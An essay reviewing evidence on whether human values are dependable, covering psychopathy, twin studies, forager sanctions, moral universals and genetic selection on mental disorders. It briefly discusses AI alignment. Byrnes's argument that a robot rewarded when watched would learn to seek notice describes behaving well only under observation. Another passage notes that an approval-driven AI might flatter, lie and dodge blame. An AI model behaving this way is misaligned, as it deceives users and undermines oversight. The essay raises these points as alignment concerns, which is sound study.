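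Byrnes prefers to describe this as a dial at an unusual setting rather than a broken part. In one experiment with a computer game, psychopaths scored fewer points than other people because they kept making choices that lost points. Many researchers would describe this as an inability to learn from punishment. Byrnes suggests that the losses may not have bothered them, or that they found pressing the key more fun than winning. If they didn't mind losing points, they should improve when the penalty is one they dislike, whereas people who can't learn from punishment should still do badly.

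The psychologist Martha Stout has observed that sociopaths (Byrnes uses the word for much the same group) often appeal for pity. Byrnes thinks most people find this unpleasant because they want approval, while a sociopath doesn't find it unpleasant and learns that it works. In May 2026 he added that some sociopaths seem to lack a firm sense of who they are. That would also fit his theory that people build much of their self-image by imagining how they look to those they admire.

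The evidence on arousal is mixed. *Psychopathy and arousal* (1977) reviewed the physiological studies of its time and found that psychopaths' arousal varied more than other people's, which doesn't fit a theory of constantly low arousal. Byrnes thinks that people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder fall into two groups, one with low arousal and one with anger problems. A sample that mixed the two might well show unusually wide variation. But researchers would first have to separate the groups by some measure other than arousal, or the theory could fit almost any result.

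*Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes a community that raises children with rewards and almost no punishment. Byrnes expects that a child with a psychopath's reward circuits would still become a psychopath there. If so, a good upbringing can't make up for missing innate rewards, and learning is dependable only if what the child inherits is dependable.

### Aeroplanes and evolution

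The main dispute about this view began when a critic wrote that AI won't face the evolutionary pressures that made humans kind, so any plan that relies on AI developing empathy is hopelessly naive. Turner replied that the same argument would show that aeroplanes can't fly, since nobody evolved them. Another defender added that the Wright brothers didn't have to evolve birds again. They watched how birds tilt their wingtips to turn, and built wings that twisted.

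Turner's reply defeats the objection as the critic stated it. A process that took millions of years to evolve may be easy to copy once somebody understands it. If certain rewards make a learner kind, the same rewards might also make a machine kind, even though it did not evolve.

The reply works less well as an explanation of why human values are reliable. Suppose that 1 child in 1,000 has a new mutation that breaks the social reward circuits, that one broken copy of a gene is enough to do this, and that these children never have children of their own. The failure rate from these mutations then stays at 1 in 1,000. If people with the mutations started having as many children as everyone else, the mutations would accumulate, and after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, nearly 1 person in 10 would carry at least one. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how people could learn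 all their values within their lifetimes while selection kept the circuits they learn with working.

An AI developer wouldn't need this kind of upkeep, because computers copy code almost perfectly. The developer's problem would be getting the rewards right to begin with. Nobody has yet identified the cells in Byrnes's circuit, so the developer can't look at it the way the Wright brothers could look at a bird's wing. One of Turner's readers suggested that evolution has also tuned human drives to keep one another in balance, so copying one alone could go badly. Byrnes's account makes this plausible. He lists flattery, lying and dodging blame among the effects of wanting approval, so an AI with that drive and no sympathy might tell people what they want to hear.

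Some critics doubt that the human process would work in a very powerful AI even if engineers copied it exactly. They say that people mostly deal with others of roughly equal power, and treat animals, which are much weaker, a good deal worse. A defender answered that the principles of bird flight produced machines that can lift a ton, though no bird can. The defender added that some people care deeply about animals, so researchers could find out how that happens. This answer reasonably supports the claim that a powerful mind can care about weaker ones, but it doesn't show that such care is dependable, because people who care deeply about animals are a minority.

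Byrnes (2025) uses the human case as a warning in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He is unsatisfied with earlier explanations of why people aren't ruthless, including shard theory, and proposes the approval drive instead. An AI that learned mainly from rewards would have no such drive unless programmers added one, and they don't yet know how. He argues that secretly rewarding a robot whenever someone noticed it following the rules wouldn't be enough, because the robot would learn to want people to notice. In humans the reward also responds to thoughts, so it works when nobody is watching.

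Language models are a different case because they learn from human writing, and so pick up some of the behaviour that approval produces in people. Byrnes leaves open whether that behaviour would last as models become more capable. If it did, a model could acquire a human motive without the human reward. That would be a third way to get social motives, besides evolving them or engineering the rewards for them.

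### What the twin studies can settle

Miller's main objection comes from behaviour genetics. In 2022 he argued that shard theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate, with a few simple drives that everyone shares and culture supplying the rest. If that were true, people's values should differ mostly because of their upbringing, but twin studies suggest that they don't.

These studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the correlation between twins on some measure of generosity is 0.50 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs. In the simplest model, heritability is twice the difference between these correlations, or 50%. That accounts for all of the resemblance between identical twins, so growing up in the same home explains none of the variation. The other 50% comes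 from experiences the twins don't share, chance in development and measurement error.

Real results often look much like this. Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined 2,748 papers on more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability across traits was 49%, and the shared family environment usually had very little effect. He puts the heritability of the main personality traits, including agreeableness, at about 40%, and reports similar findings for political and religious attitudes. In one study of children aged two to seven, the heritability of helpful and considerate behaviour rose with age while the effect of the shared home fell. Miller expected shard theory to predict the opposite, with genes mattering less as children grow up and gain experience.

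Pope was surprised to be described as a blank-slate theorist, since he roughly guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in values. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much. Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our ancestors did no algebra and so could not have been selected for it. Genes could affect mathematical ability by changing how quickly some part of the brain learns, and they could affect values in the same way.

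Byrnes explained why heritability might rise with age. People try out different friends, jobs and opinions, and keep the ones that suit their inborn rewards. A sheltered girl whose temperament would make authoritarian politics appealing can't adopt it until she has heard of it. By middle age she will probably have come across it, and her politics will then differ from those of someone with another temperament. Some inborn rewards also change on their own timetable, as sex drive does at puberty.

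These answers rebut the charge that heritable values refute shard theory. They also imply that if inherited differences in reward push people towards different values over a lifetime, learning doesn't correct those differences and may even magnify them. Learning can still be dependable, but only when it starts from inborn rewards within the usual range.

Nearly all the twin studies compare people within one culture, so they provide very little evidence about values that everyone in the culture absorbs. If a whole country taught its children to despise a neighbouring one, the shared home could still appear to have no effect, because every home would be teaching the same thing. The finding that differences between ordinary homes matter little also doesn't mean that a child could do without a home.

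Miller himself made a related point about lungs, which grow properly only in air with the usual gases at the usual pressures. Nobody would say that lungs learn their shape from the air. Selection built a growth process that relies on air, which is always there. It may similarly have built a way of learning that relies on parents, playmates and people who object to being hit, in which case learning and selection would depend on each other.

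### What should break values and what shouldn't

If this view is right, basic social motives depend on relatively few inherited parts, and damage elsewhere should leave those motives mostly intact. A mutation that causes blindness, clumsiness or slow learning may change how a child shows affection without removing the affection. A mutation that weakens the pleasure of company or approval should make a child unusual from early on, even in a loving family. Both results are compatible with the selection view. But in its stronger form, concern for others depends on hundreds or thousands of specialised genes, and this version predicts that many kinds of mutation will damage that concern directly.

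Even a simple circuit may depend on many genes. Miller cites a map of gene activity in which more than 80% of genes were active in at least one of the 190 brain structures examined. Many of the genes that build the hypothalamus must also help to build other things, so harmful mutations might affect the reward circuits quite often, though usually along with much else. People whose mutations severely impair thinking or movement are therefore the most useful test of the view. If most of them are still affectionate and distressed by other people's pain, the inherited basis of those feelings is either small or well protected.

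The view also predicts that people with similar reward circuits who grow up in very different places will love different people, admire different heroes and follow different rules. Nearly all of them should still love someone, admire someone and follow some set of rules.

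## The view that human values are less dependable than they look

The selection view and the learning view both assume that most people behave well because they have good motives. A third, more sceptical view is that people behave well largely because others of roughly equal power are watching and will gossip, retaliate or call for help if they behave badly. Real concern for others may still exist, but if it causes less good behaviour than it seems to, there is less reliability in people's values to explain.

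### Coalitions against bullies

Among chimpanzees, the top male takes the food and mates he wants because he can beat any other male, sometimes with an ally's help. By contrast, in every nomadic hunter-gatherer society that anthropologists have described, men regard each other as equals and don't tolerate orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that these men still have the urge to dominate. The weaker ones join forces to keep the strongest down, first with gossip and ridicule, then with expulsion or killing if those fail.

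Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, uses Boehm's work to argue that early humans imposed moral rules on each other by force. Boehm found records of 45 executions in 24 of the 50 foraging bands he examined. Bands most often killed people for intimidating the group, through violence or supposed sorcery, but also for theft, adultery or failing to share meat. The true number is probably higher, because foragers have learned to hide executions from outside authorities.

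Milder sanctions are far more common. When the Mbuti of central Africa hunt with nets, the men set their nets in a long semicircle, the women and children drive animals towards it, and each man keeps what his own net catches. A man named Cephu once secretly moved his net in front of the others. Another hunter saw him, and most of the camp had heard by the time Cephu got back. People called him an animal, and one man said he hoped Cephu would fall on his spear. Cephu burst into tears. He said it had been a mistake, then that he was a chief and deserved a better place. Somebody told him to go and be a chief elsewhere, where his family would have starved. He apologised and gave up all his meat, and a few hours later he was singing with everyone else.

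Cephu cheated when he thought nobody could see him and gave way when the others threatened him, much as the sceptical view would predict. Erdal and Whiten dispute Boehm's account of forager equality. They think foragers simply refuse to obey would-be leaders, in which case no coalition is in charge and nobody has the power to impose rules. Cofnas sides with Boehm because bands also make their best hunters share meat, which they couldn't do just by ignoring orders.

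Evidence from a wider range of societies supports Boehm's account less clearly. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) searched descriptions of 131 mostly non-industrial societies for punishments of adultery, rape, cowardice in war and breaches of religious or food rules. About a third of the descriptions mentioned execution. Execution was somewhat more common in societies with social ranks, while egalitarian societies were more likely to punish people by damaging their reputations. But the study left out murder and bullying, and Boehm's bands killed people most often for intimidation and violence. Longer descriptions also mentioned more punishments of every kind, so some punishments may be missing only because the descriptions were short.

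Experiments show more directly that sanctions change what people do. In one that Cofnas describes, players repeatedly chose between two groups and then decided how much to pay into a common fund. In one group, players could spend money to punish or reward each other. Most people started in the other group, where contributions soon collapsed because some players took the benefits without paying. Contributions in the group with sanctions rose almost to the maximum, and the great majority of players who had started without sanctions eventually switched and paid their share. This result doesn't show that those players cared only about money, since some may have stopped contributing because they were tired of paying for people who didn't.

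### When power is unequal

In that experiment, any player could punish any other. Outside the laboratory, people can rarely punish someone much stronger than themselves. So if people behave well mostly because others can punish them, they should behave worse as they gain power over others.

History gives this some support. Once people settled down and began to store food, their societies became even more hierarchical than chimpanzee groups. If foragers were equal because they had lost the wish to dominate, the later rise of kings is hard to explain. In 1492 Isabella and Ferdinand ordered the Jews of Spain to convert, leave or be executed, and more than two-thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholic, at least nominally. No forager had the power to give such an order. The conversions also show how little we can learn about people's beliefs from what they do under threat.

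Our treatment of animals also suggests that human values are less dependable than they look. A pig can't retaliate or damage a farmer's reputation, and most people accept treatment of pigs that they would never accept for a neighbour. Critics of plans to give a very powerful AI human-like kindness rely on this comparison. They also doubt that someone who had held total power since childhood, and had learned to settle every conflict by destroying the opposition, would care much about others.

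But a newborn baby is weaker than a pig, and few parents look after their babies out of fear that others will punish them if they don't. Natural selection explains parental care much better than sanctions do. Animals also differ from people in more than power, since they aren't our relatives and can't tell us what they want. Rulers aren't a random sample of humanity either, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power and keep it. Equal power evidently protects people from one another, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much of ordinary decency depends on it.

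### Rules that nearly everyone shares

The similarity of moral rules around the world might seem to count against the sceptical view. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for seven rules in descriptions of 60 societies. They took the rules from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, and argue that each solves a common problem of cooperation. The 60 societies are a standard sample from six regions, chosen to limit resemblances due only to shared ancestry or copying. At least one trained researcher had lived in each society for more than a year and knew the language.

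Curry and Mullins read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 that seemed relevant, and the three settled every disagreement through discussion. They found 962 cases in which a text presented one of the seven kinds of behaviour as good or bad, and in 961 of them the text presented it as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid.

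| Rule | Societies where the readers found it |
|---|---|
| Respect other people's property | 90% |
| Help your family | 78% |
| Help your group | 73% |
| Return favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respect your superiors | 58% |
| Be brave | 53% |
| Divide disputed things fairly | 15% |

The researchers found more of the rules in societies with longer descriptions, and they counted dividing something as fairness only when it settled or prevented a dispute, so the lower figures don't mean that most societies reject fairness. The third reader at first counted sharing in general, so agreement on fairness was poor until the readers discussed it.

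The result of 961 out of 962 is less striking than it looks, because the instructions tilted it towards approval by telling readers that a phrase such as "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what finding would count against the theory, and noted that it doesn't separate what is innate from what people learn. He also thought it left out much of morality, including rules about sex and the dead, and the wrongness of punching somebody in the face.

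Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies. They listed words for keeping and breaking each rule, expanded the lists with a database of related words, removed terms that didn't belong, and used software to count how often the words appeared. Most of the rules again turned up in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living. The results agreed with the earlier readings well enough to validate the method. A word count can cover far more text than three readers can, but it misses much of the context. Both studies started from the same seven rules, so the second can't show that these are the right ones to look for.

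The larger problem for value reliability is that both studies measure what people call good, which can be very different from what they do. In an older survey cited by Garfield and colleagues, 53 of 116 societies condemned extramarital sex for both sexes, and another 50 condemned it only for women. Yet it was common among men in 38 of the 55 societies with data on men, and among women in 32 of the 56 with data on women.

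The seven rules also allow a lot of cruelty. Curry and colleagues counted revenge as a way of returning injuries, and going to war for one's group as a way of helping it. A person could follow all seven rules and show strangers no mercy. Cofnas adds that people everywhere face some of the same problems, so similar rules can arise without an instinct for each rule. A majority in any society has reason to punish thieves and deserters, whatever its members feel about each other. We should therefore expect shared rules on both the sceptical view and the selection view.

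### How many people lack concern

Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% by pooling samples with rates from 0% to 21%. The estimate varies greatly with the measure and the people studied.

| Measure or group | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised or its short version | 1.2% |
| Other measures | 5.4% |
| Adults in the community | 1.9% |
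| University students | 8.1% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% |
| Women | 2.9% |
| Men | 7.9% |

The definitions explain some of this. Three of the 15 studies counted people as psychopathic if they scored above 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of the group used to set the scale will score above 70, however kind or callous the group is. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised may miss callous people who have never been in trouble with the law, because researchers developed it with prisoners and it includes items on juvenile delinquency and the variety of a person's crimes.

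The type of sample also matters, perhaps more than the measure. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed both together, the effect of the measure narrowly missed statistical significance, while the differences between samples remained. The high figure for organisations comes from only three studies with 668 people, mostly managers, purchasing staff and advertising workers, so it is weak evidence about workplaces in general.

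Callous people who stay out of trouble are good evidence for the sceptical view. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people who felt no remorse or love but seemed normal and charming, and he thought some of them would never commit a crime. If such a person can pass as an ordinary colleague for decades, self-interest and sanctions are enough to produce a lot of acceptable behaviour, and everyone else's good behaviour is weaker evidence of concern for others than it appears. But the sceptical view is about how ordinary people would act if they were sure of getting away with wrongdoing, which psychopathy questionnaires don't measure.

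### Disorder or strategy

Selection won't preserve kindness if callous people have more children than kind ones. Some researchers regard psychopathy as a disorder caused by a problem in development. Others think it is a strategy that selection has maintained because exploiting people can bring a reproductive advantage.

Callousness may well help people find partners. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro report that people with traits of the "cluster B" personality disorders, which include antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder, have about three times as many sexual partners as others. Several studies found that they also had more children. The result is less clear for psychopathy itself, because poor parenting may cancel the advantage and contraception has partly separated sex from reproduction.

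Lalumière, Harris and Rice (2001) tested the two theories in *Psychopathy and developmental instability*. They reasoned that if psychopathy results from disturbed development, psychopaths should show other signs of it. They checked the clinical files of about 800 male offenders for problems during pregnancy, at birth and soon afterwards, and found fewer among psychopathic offenders than among other offenders. They also measured about 70 men for small random differences between the left and right sides of the body, which can result from disturbed development. Offenders were less symmetrical than non-offenders, but psychopathic offenders were more symmetrical than other offenders.

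These results count against the idea that psychopathy is simply a more severe form of whatever damage leads other men into crime. They are weaker evidence that psychopaths developed normally, because other offenders are a poor standard of healthy development and the study of symmetry was small. The samples also include only men who were caught, and psychopaths in prison may differ from those outside.

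Pullman and colleagues (2021) applied the same reasoning to handedness in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*. People who aren't right-handed are more common in some groups with disorders of brain development, so a high rate among psychopaths would suggest that psychopathy is a disorder. Across 16 studies, they found no overall link between psychopathy and handedness in community, prison or psychiatric samples. Among offenders, right-handedness tended to be slightly more common in those with more callous and manipulative traits, and less common in those with more impulsive and antisocial traits. "Psychopathy" may therefore combine two things with different causes. Handedness is also a weak test, because most left-handed people have no disorder.

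Both tests leave out the possibility that psychopaths have an unusually low level of a normal trait, just as some people are very short without their height being an illness or an adaptation. Such people would show no unusual signs of damage, and selection would not need to have favored psychopathy. Failing to find damage is therefore not enough to show that psychopathy is an adaptation.

Counting children is a more direct test. *Criminal offending as part of an alternative reproductive strategy* (Yao et al., 2014) used Swedish national registers to compare people convicted of a crime with people who had never been convicted. Offenders had more children on average, and the difference came from having children with several partners. They were also less likely to marry, but those who did were more likely to remarry.

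Using national registers avoids the problem of studying only prisoners or volunteers. But a conviction is a poor measure of callousness, since people also break the law because they are poor, drunk or impulsive. Impulsiveness alone might explain some of the extra children, given that Icelanders with a higher genetic risk of ADHD also have larger families. Poverty and leaving school early could lead to both convictions and early parenthood. And modern Sweden helps to support children whose fathers don't, so a strategy that works there might have failed among foragers, where a child could die because its father was absent. The Swedish figures show that selection doesn't reliably work against people who break rules, but they don't show that callousness evolved because it helped people have more children.

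### How cheats can persist

The selection view already allows for a small number of cheats, who do well only while most people cooperate. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it can keep the share of cheats at a stable level.

Suppose each adult pairs with one partner at random, and children resemble their parents. The table gives invented figures for the average number of children per person.

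| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Cheat | 2.1 | 0 |

When 1% of people are cheats, nearly all their partners cooperate, so cheats average 2.08 children against 2.00 for cooperators, and cheating spreads. When 20% are cheats, they meet each other much more often and average only 1.68 children against 1.98 for cooperators, so cheating declines. At 5%, both average 1.995 children, and selection brings the population back to this level if chance moves it away.

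A cheat has 0.1 more children than a cooperator when the partner cooperates and 1.9 fewer when the partner cheats, so the stable share of cheats is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9), or 5%. If the gain were 0.2, the share would be about 9.5%. If other adults punished cheats severely enough to wipe out the gain, cheats would have no advantage even when rare, and selection would remove them. Punishment can therefore change which traits people inherit as well as how they behave.

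This average level of cheating could arise if one person in 20 cheated all the time or if everyone cheated one time in 20. The second possibility is closer to the sceptical view, in which ordinary people behave badly when the opportunity is good enough. Real populations could easily contain a mixture.

The example shows that selection can maintain a callous minority indefinitely, but not that it does. To test this, researchers would have to check whether callous people have more children where they are rare and fewer where they are common. The Swedish comparison can't show whether they do, because it gives only one average for one country.

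### Why sanctions need people who care

A society of people who cared only about avoiding punishment would be very expensive to police. Suppose stealing brings in 10 days' food and the fine is 50 days' food. Someone who cares only about food will steal whenever the chance of being fined is below 1 in 5. If everyone reasoned like this, the community would have to catch at least a fifth of thieves to deter theft. If 95% of people would never steal from a neighbour anyway, the community has far fewer people to watch.

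The sanctions that are easiest to impose, such as ridicule, work only on people who care what others think. Yet Cofnas reports that the vast majority of rule-breakers in foraging bands reform after mild punishments of this kind. Cephu cried at the insults, before anyone had told him to leave. If Byrnes is right that approval is itself a reward, gossip can secure much of the compliance that would otherwise require force.

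Someone also has to do the punishing, which can be dangerous. In one mathematical model that Cofnas discusses, people signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others signal too, which lowers the risk to each. Cofnas thinks real bands went further and agreed on rules and punishments together. In either case, the coalition has to outnumber the people it controls. A band of 30 adults can deal with one bully, but not 20 of them. Even Isabella and Ferdinand depended on soldiers who accepted their authority.

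Punishers need not be selfless, however, because self-interest can supply some of the enforcement. Garfield and colleagues cite a study of 444 offences among the Mentawai, who grow crops in Indonesia, that found no evidence that uninvolved people punished offenders. The demand for punishment usually came from victims or others with a grievance, though outsiders often acted as mediators. In 333 court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, people with no direct stake often played an important part, mainly by helping to repair relationships.

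Boehm's theory also implies that sanctions eventually changed people's motives. Humans were regularly hunting large animals by about 250,000 years ago, and he thinks sharing the meat gave bands a strong reason to control bullies. Someone who obeyed the rules only when watched would sooner or later misjudge who was watching. People who had made the rules their own would avoid that mistake, so collective punishment would have favoured a conscience. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* adds that an alliance able to kill the strongest man could kill anyone, which made it dangerous to be known as selfish or troublesome.

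Even infrequent punishment of this kind could have mattered. At 25 years per generation, 250,000 years is 10,000 generations. If a gene variant that made people more likely to break rules reduced its carriers' number of children by just 0.1%, its frequency relative to the alternative would fall by a factor of about 22,000 over that time, ignoring new mutations. But nobody knows how large the real effect was. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes the primatologist Richard Wrangham, who supports the theory, conceding that past execution rates are impossible to quantify. Nor can we calculate a rate from Boehm's 45 executions without knowing how many people were in the bands and how long observers followed them.

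If Boehm is right, fear of other people helped to produce a conscience that works even when nobody else is there. But that conscience follows the group's rules, and bands punished supposed sorcery as well as theft. Someone with a strong conscience would return a neighbour's lost knife, and might also help to kill a neighbour whom everyone believed to be a sorcerer.

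## How strongly selection removes gene variants that harm the mind

About 1% of people develop schizophrenia, a severe illness that usually involves hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking. Twin studies attribute most of the variation in risk to genes, and people with the illness have far fewer children than average, so selection should have removed the responsible variants long ago. In *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, Keller and Miller (2006) argued that selection constantly removes such variants, but new mutations in a great many genes keep replacing them.

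Schizophrenia is highly heritable and common, and people who have it tend to have few children. Doi, Hoshi and colleagues (2009) call this combination a "Devil's triangle" in *Persistence Criteria for Susceptibility Genes for Schizophrenia*. Most diseases have at most two of these properties. Type 2 diabetes is common and heritable, but it mostly develops after people have had their children. Severe genetic diseases of childhood are heritable and prevent people from having children, but they are rare. Childhood infections and injuries can be common and deadly, but their causes are mainly environmental.

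Some of the published replies to Keller and Miller doubted that there was much to explain. Mayo and Leach (2006), in *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common relative to other such non-mental disorders*, accepted Keller and Miller's answer but questioned the paradox it was meant to resolve. *High mental disorder rates are based on invalid measures* (2006) argues that surveys count many people who have no disorder, and that true disorders may come from unlucky combinations of normal variants. The objection about overcounting is somewhat persuasive for mild depression or anxiety, but much less so for an illness as disabling as schizophrenia.

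### How mutation and selection balance

Suppose one broken copy of a gene is enough to harm its carrier. Let *u* be the chance that a working copy breaks on its way from parent to child. Let *s* be the proportional reduction in the number of children carriers have, so that *s* = 0.5 means they have half as many as other people. Let *q* be the share of the gene's copies in the population that are broken.

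In each generation, mutation adds about *u* to *q*, and selection removes about *s* × *q*. While broken copies are very rare, mutation adds more than selection removes, so *q* rises. It stops rising when the two amounts are equal:

*u* = *s* × *q*, and therefore *q* = *u* / *s*

This is called mutation-selection balance. Everybody has two copies of the gene, so the share of people who carry a broken copy is about 2*u* / *s*.

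Suppose the mutation rate *u* is 1 in 100,000 per gene and *s* is 0.5. This mutation rate is realistic, since *Paradox of schizophrenia genetics* (Doi, Hoshi and colleagues, 2012) uses an average of 1.48 in 100,000. Then 1 copy of the gene in 50,000 is broken, and 1 person in 25,000 is a carrier. But if there are 1,000 genes like this, about 4% of people carry a broken copy of at least one of them. So selection can keep each variant extremely rare and still leave a common problem if enough genes can break.

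The equation also gives the fraction of carriers whose mutation is new (de novo) rather than inherited. New copies make up *u* / *q* of all broken copies, which equals *s*. If carriers have half as many children as other people, half of them should have a de novo mutation. If they have only 1% fewer children, 1 in 100 should have one. Geneticists can therefore estimate how strong selection is by testing whether carriers' parents have the mutation.

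### What happens when selection stops

Now suppose that carriers start having as many children as everybody else. Mutation still adds *u* in each generation, but nothing removes it, so after *t* generations:

*q* = *u* / *s* + *t* × *u* = (*u* / *s*) × (1 + *s* × *t*)

The frequency has risen by a factor of 1 + *s* after one generation and 1 + 10*s* after ten, or 1.5 and 6 if *s* = 0.5. In the example with 1,000 genes, the number of broken copies per 100 people would rise from 4 to 6 after one generation, 24 after ten and 204 after a hundred. By then, nearly nine people in ten would have at least one.

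Selection does little in one generation because, at balance, it removes only as many broken copies as mutation adds. Stopping it for one generation would therefore leave only 2 extra broken copies per 100 people in this example. The damage becomes large only if selection stays stopped for many generations and the broken copies accumulate.

When selection stops, the number of broken copies added each generation doesn't depend on how harmful they are, but the number already present does. If a broken copy reduced fitness by 1%, the same 1,000 genes would already have 200 broken copies per 100 people, so 2 more would hardly matter. The number doubles after 1 / *s* generations, where *s* is the reduction in fitness. That is two generations when the reduction is 50% and a hundred when it is 1%. The most harmful variants therefore increase fastest relative to their starting number.

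The model assumes a large population and a constant reduction in fitness from each harmful variant. It leaves out any tendency for several such variants to do more damage together than they would separately.

Some writers think people in rich countries have already lost part of this filter. According to *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, birth control practically ended selection on the physical capacity to have children, because couples now choose family size mainly on economic grounds. If selection against severe mental disorders had also practically ended, people with these disorders should now have about as many children as everyone else.

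### How many children patients have

Power, Kyaga and colleagues (2013), in *Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa*, used national registers to count the children of 2,356,598 people born in Sweden between 1950 and 1970. The youngest were about 40, so most had finished having children. The researchers identified patients from hospital records, then compared the patients and their unaffected siblings with people of the same sex, adjusting for birth year and parents' education.

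In the table, 1.00 means as many children as the general population. A dash means no clear difference from it.

| Condition | Men | Women | Brothers | Sisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Autism | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.94 | – |
| Anorexia | 0.54 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.75 | 0.85 | – | 1.03 |
| Substance abuse | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Depression | 0.93 | – | 1.01 | 1.04 |

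The patients' siblings share many of their variants. If those variants persist because they help people who stay well, the siblings should have enough extra children to make up for the patients having fewer. New mutations wouldn't produce this increase, since a brother or sister usually doesn't have them.

The siblings of people with schizophrenia did not have nearly enough children to make up for how few the patients had. Patients had 0.61 children on average, against 1.76 for everyone born in those years. With about 1.5 unaffected siblings per patient, each sibling would have needed roughly 43% more children than average to make up the difference. Sisters had 2% more and brothers 3% fewer. Patients and siblings together made up 2.2% of their generation, but Power and colleagues estimated that their children would make up only 1.6% of the next, a fall of about a quarter when calculated from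 unrounded figures. The estimated fall was 28% for autism, 10% for anorexia, 6% for bipolar disorder and 3% for substance abuse. For depression, the share rose by 1%, because the siblings' extra children more than made up for the patients' lower fertility.

Several things could make the patients' figures too low. Psychiatric drugs and long hospital stays can reduce the number of children people have, and some men may not be recorded as fathers. Sweden also sterilised some psychiatric patients until the 1970s, but most of the people it sterilised were women, so this doesn't explain why the shortfall is larger in men. Hospital records also mainly cover the more severe cases, so the results probably exaggerate how much milder cases reduce the number of children people have.

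Sweden in the late twentieth century was also very unlike the places where people evolved. Power and colleagues reply that people with these disorders have fewer children largely because they don't find partners. That happens before contraception matters, so the reduction may have been similar in the past. This is plausible for schizophrenia and autism, where the effect is very large. It's less convincing for conditions with a small effect, because a change in customs could easily reverse it. *Fitness consequences of depressive symptoms vary between generations*, based on a large group of women, gives a reason not to treat *s* as a constant.

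The same paper argues that strong selection is hard to reconcile with the rise in mental illness over the twentieth century. But strong selection lowers prevalence only if nothing replaces the variants it removes. A century is also only about four generations, and changes in diagnosis or living conditions can alter the number of patients much faster than genes usually can.

### Rare variants with large effects

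Schizophrenia fits the prediction that the most harmful variants should be the rarest. By 2023, geneticists had linked the illness to three kinds of variant (Owen, Legge and colleagues, 2023, *Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications*).

The first specific genetic risk factor that researchers established for schizophrenia was a copy-number variant, a stretch of DNA that is missing or duplicated. Twelve copy-number variants are now firmly linked to schizophrenia. Each occurs in 0.015% to 0.64% of patients and multiplies the odds of developing it by 1.8 to 81, though the higher estimates are based on very few people.

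Very rare changes within genes can have effects almost as large. One project compared the protein-coding DNA of 24,248 patients and 97,322 other people, and also looked for new mutations in 3,402 families. In ten genes, damaging variants were clearly more frequent among patients and multiplied the odds of the illness by 3 to 50. Common variants mostly have much smaller effects. A study of 76,755 patients and 243,649 other people found 287 places in the genome where a common variant was linked to the illness. These variants multiplied the odds by 1.06 on average and by 1.23 at most.

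Nobody has found a common variant with a large effect. Such variants are the easiest to find, so their absence can't be due to small studies. We can't infer anything about selection from the shortage of variants that are both rare and weak, because studies can easily miss them.

Owen (2023), in *Genomic insights into schizophrenia*, reports that rare damaging mutations are most enriched in people with intellectual disability, followed by those with autism, ADHD and schizophrenia. Many of the same genes are involved in all four. He therefore ranks the conditions on one scale by how badly brain development was disrupted. That ranking doesn't match how many children people have, since people with ADHD in Iceland have more than average and people with schizophrenia have far fewer. A mutation can evidently disrupt development without reducing the number of descendants.

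Most of these variants have several effects, which makes it hard to say what selection is acting against. In *Reproductive fitness and genetic risk of psychiatric disorders in the general population*, Mullins, Ingason and colleagues (2017) used DNA data from 150,656 Icelanders, about half the country. They looked at people over 45 who had no diagnosis of autism, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or intellectual disability. The 469 who carried one of eleven high-risk copy-number variants had 0.28 fewer children on average than the 91,987 who didn't, and the difference was larger in men. If Icelanders of that age had two or three children on average, carriers had roughly 9–14% fewer. Some of these variants also lower intelligence or cause physical problems, so selection can act on them without anyone becoming mentally ill.

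*Reduced reproductive success is associated with selective constraint on human genes* (2022) covers all the genes that selection protects most strongly, not only known psychiatric genes. Most of them have no known link to any disease. People with a damaged copy of one of these genes are more likely to be childless, and the paper suggests that they are less likely to find partners. The effect is stronger in men than in women.

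This lower reproductive success may account for about 20% of the selection against variants that disable one copy of a gene, yet such variants account for less than 1% of the overall likelihood of being childless. These figures are compatible because most childless people are childless for other reasons, such as their social circumstances. Carriers still have fewer children on average, and even a small shortfall is enough for purifying selection if it is consistent. So selection can do much to keep a set of genes intact even when damage to those genes explains very little about who has children.

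### Common variants that selection barely touches

Rare variants are the best evidence of selection, but they explain little of the inherited risk. Owen and colleagues estimate that common variants account for about 25% of the variation in people's risk of schizophrenia. Rare changes within genes account for about 2%, and large copy-number variants may account for about another 2%. Much of the remaining inherited risk is unexplained.

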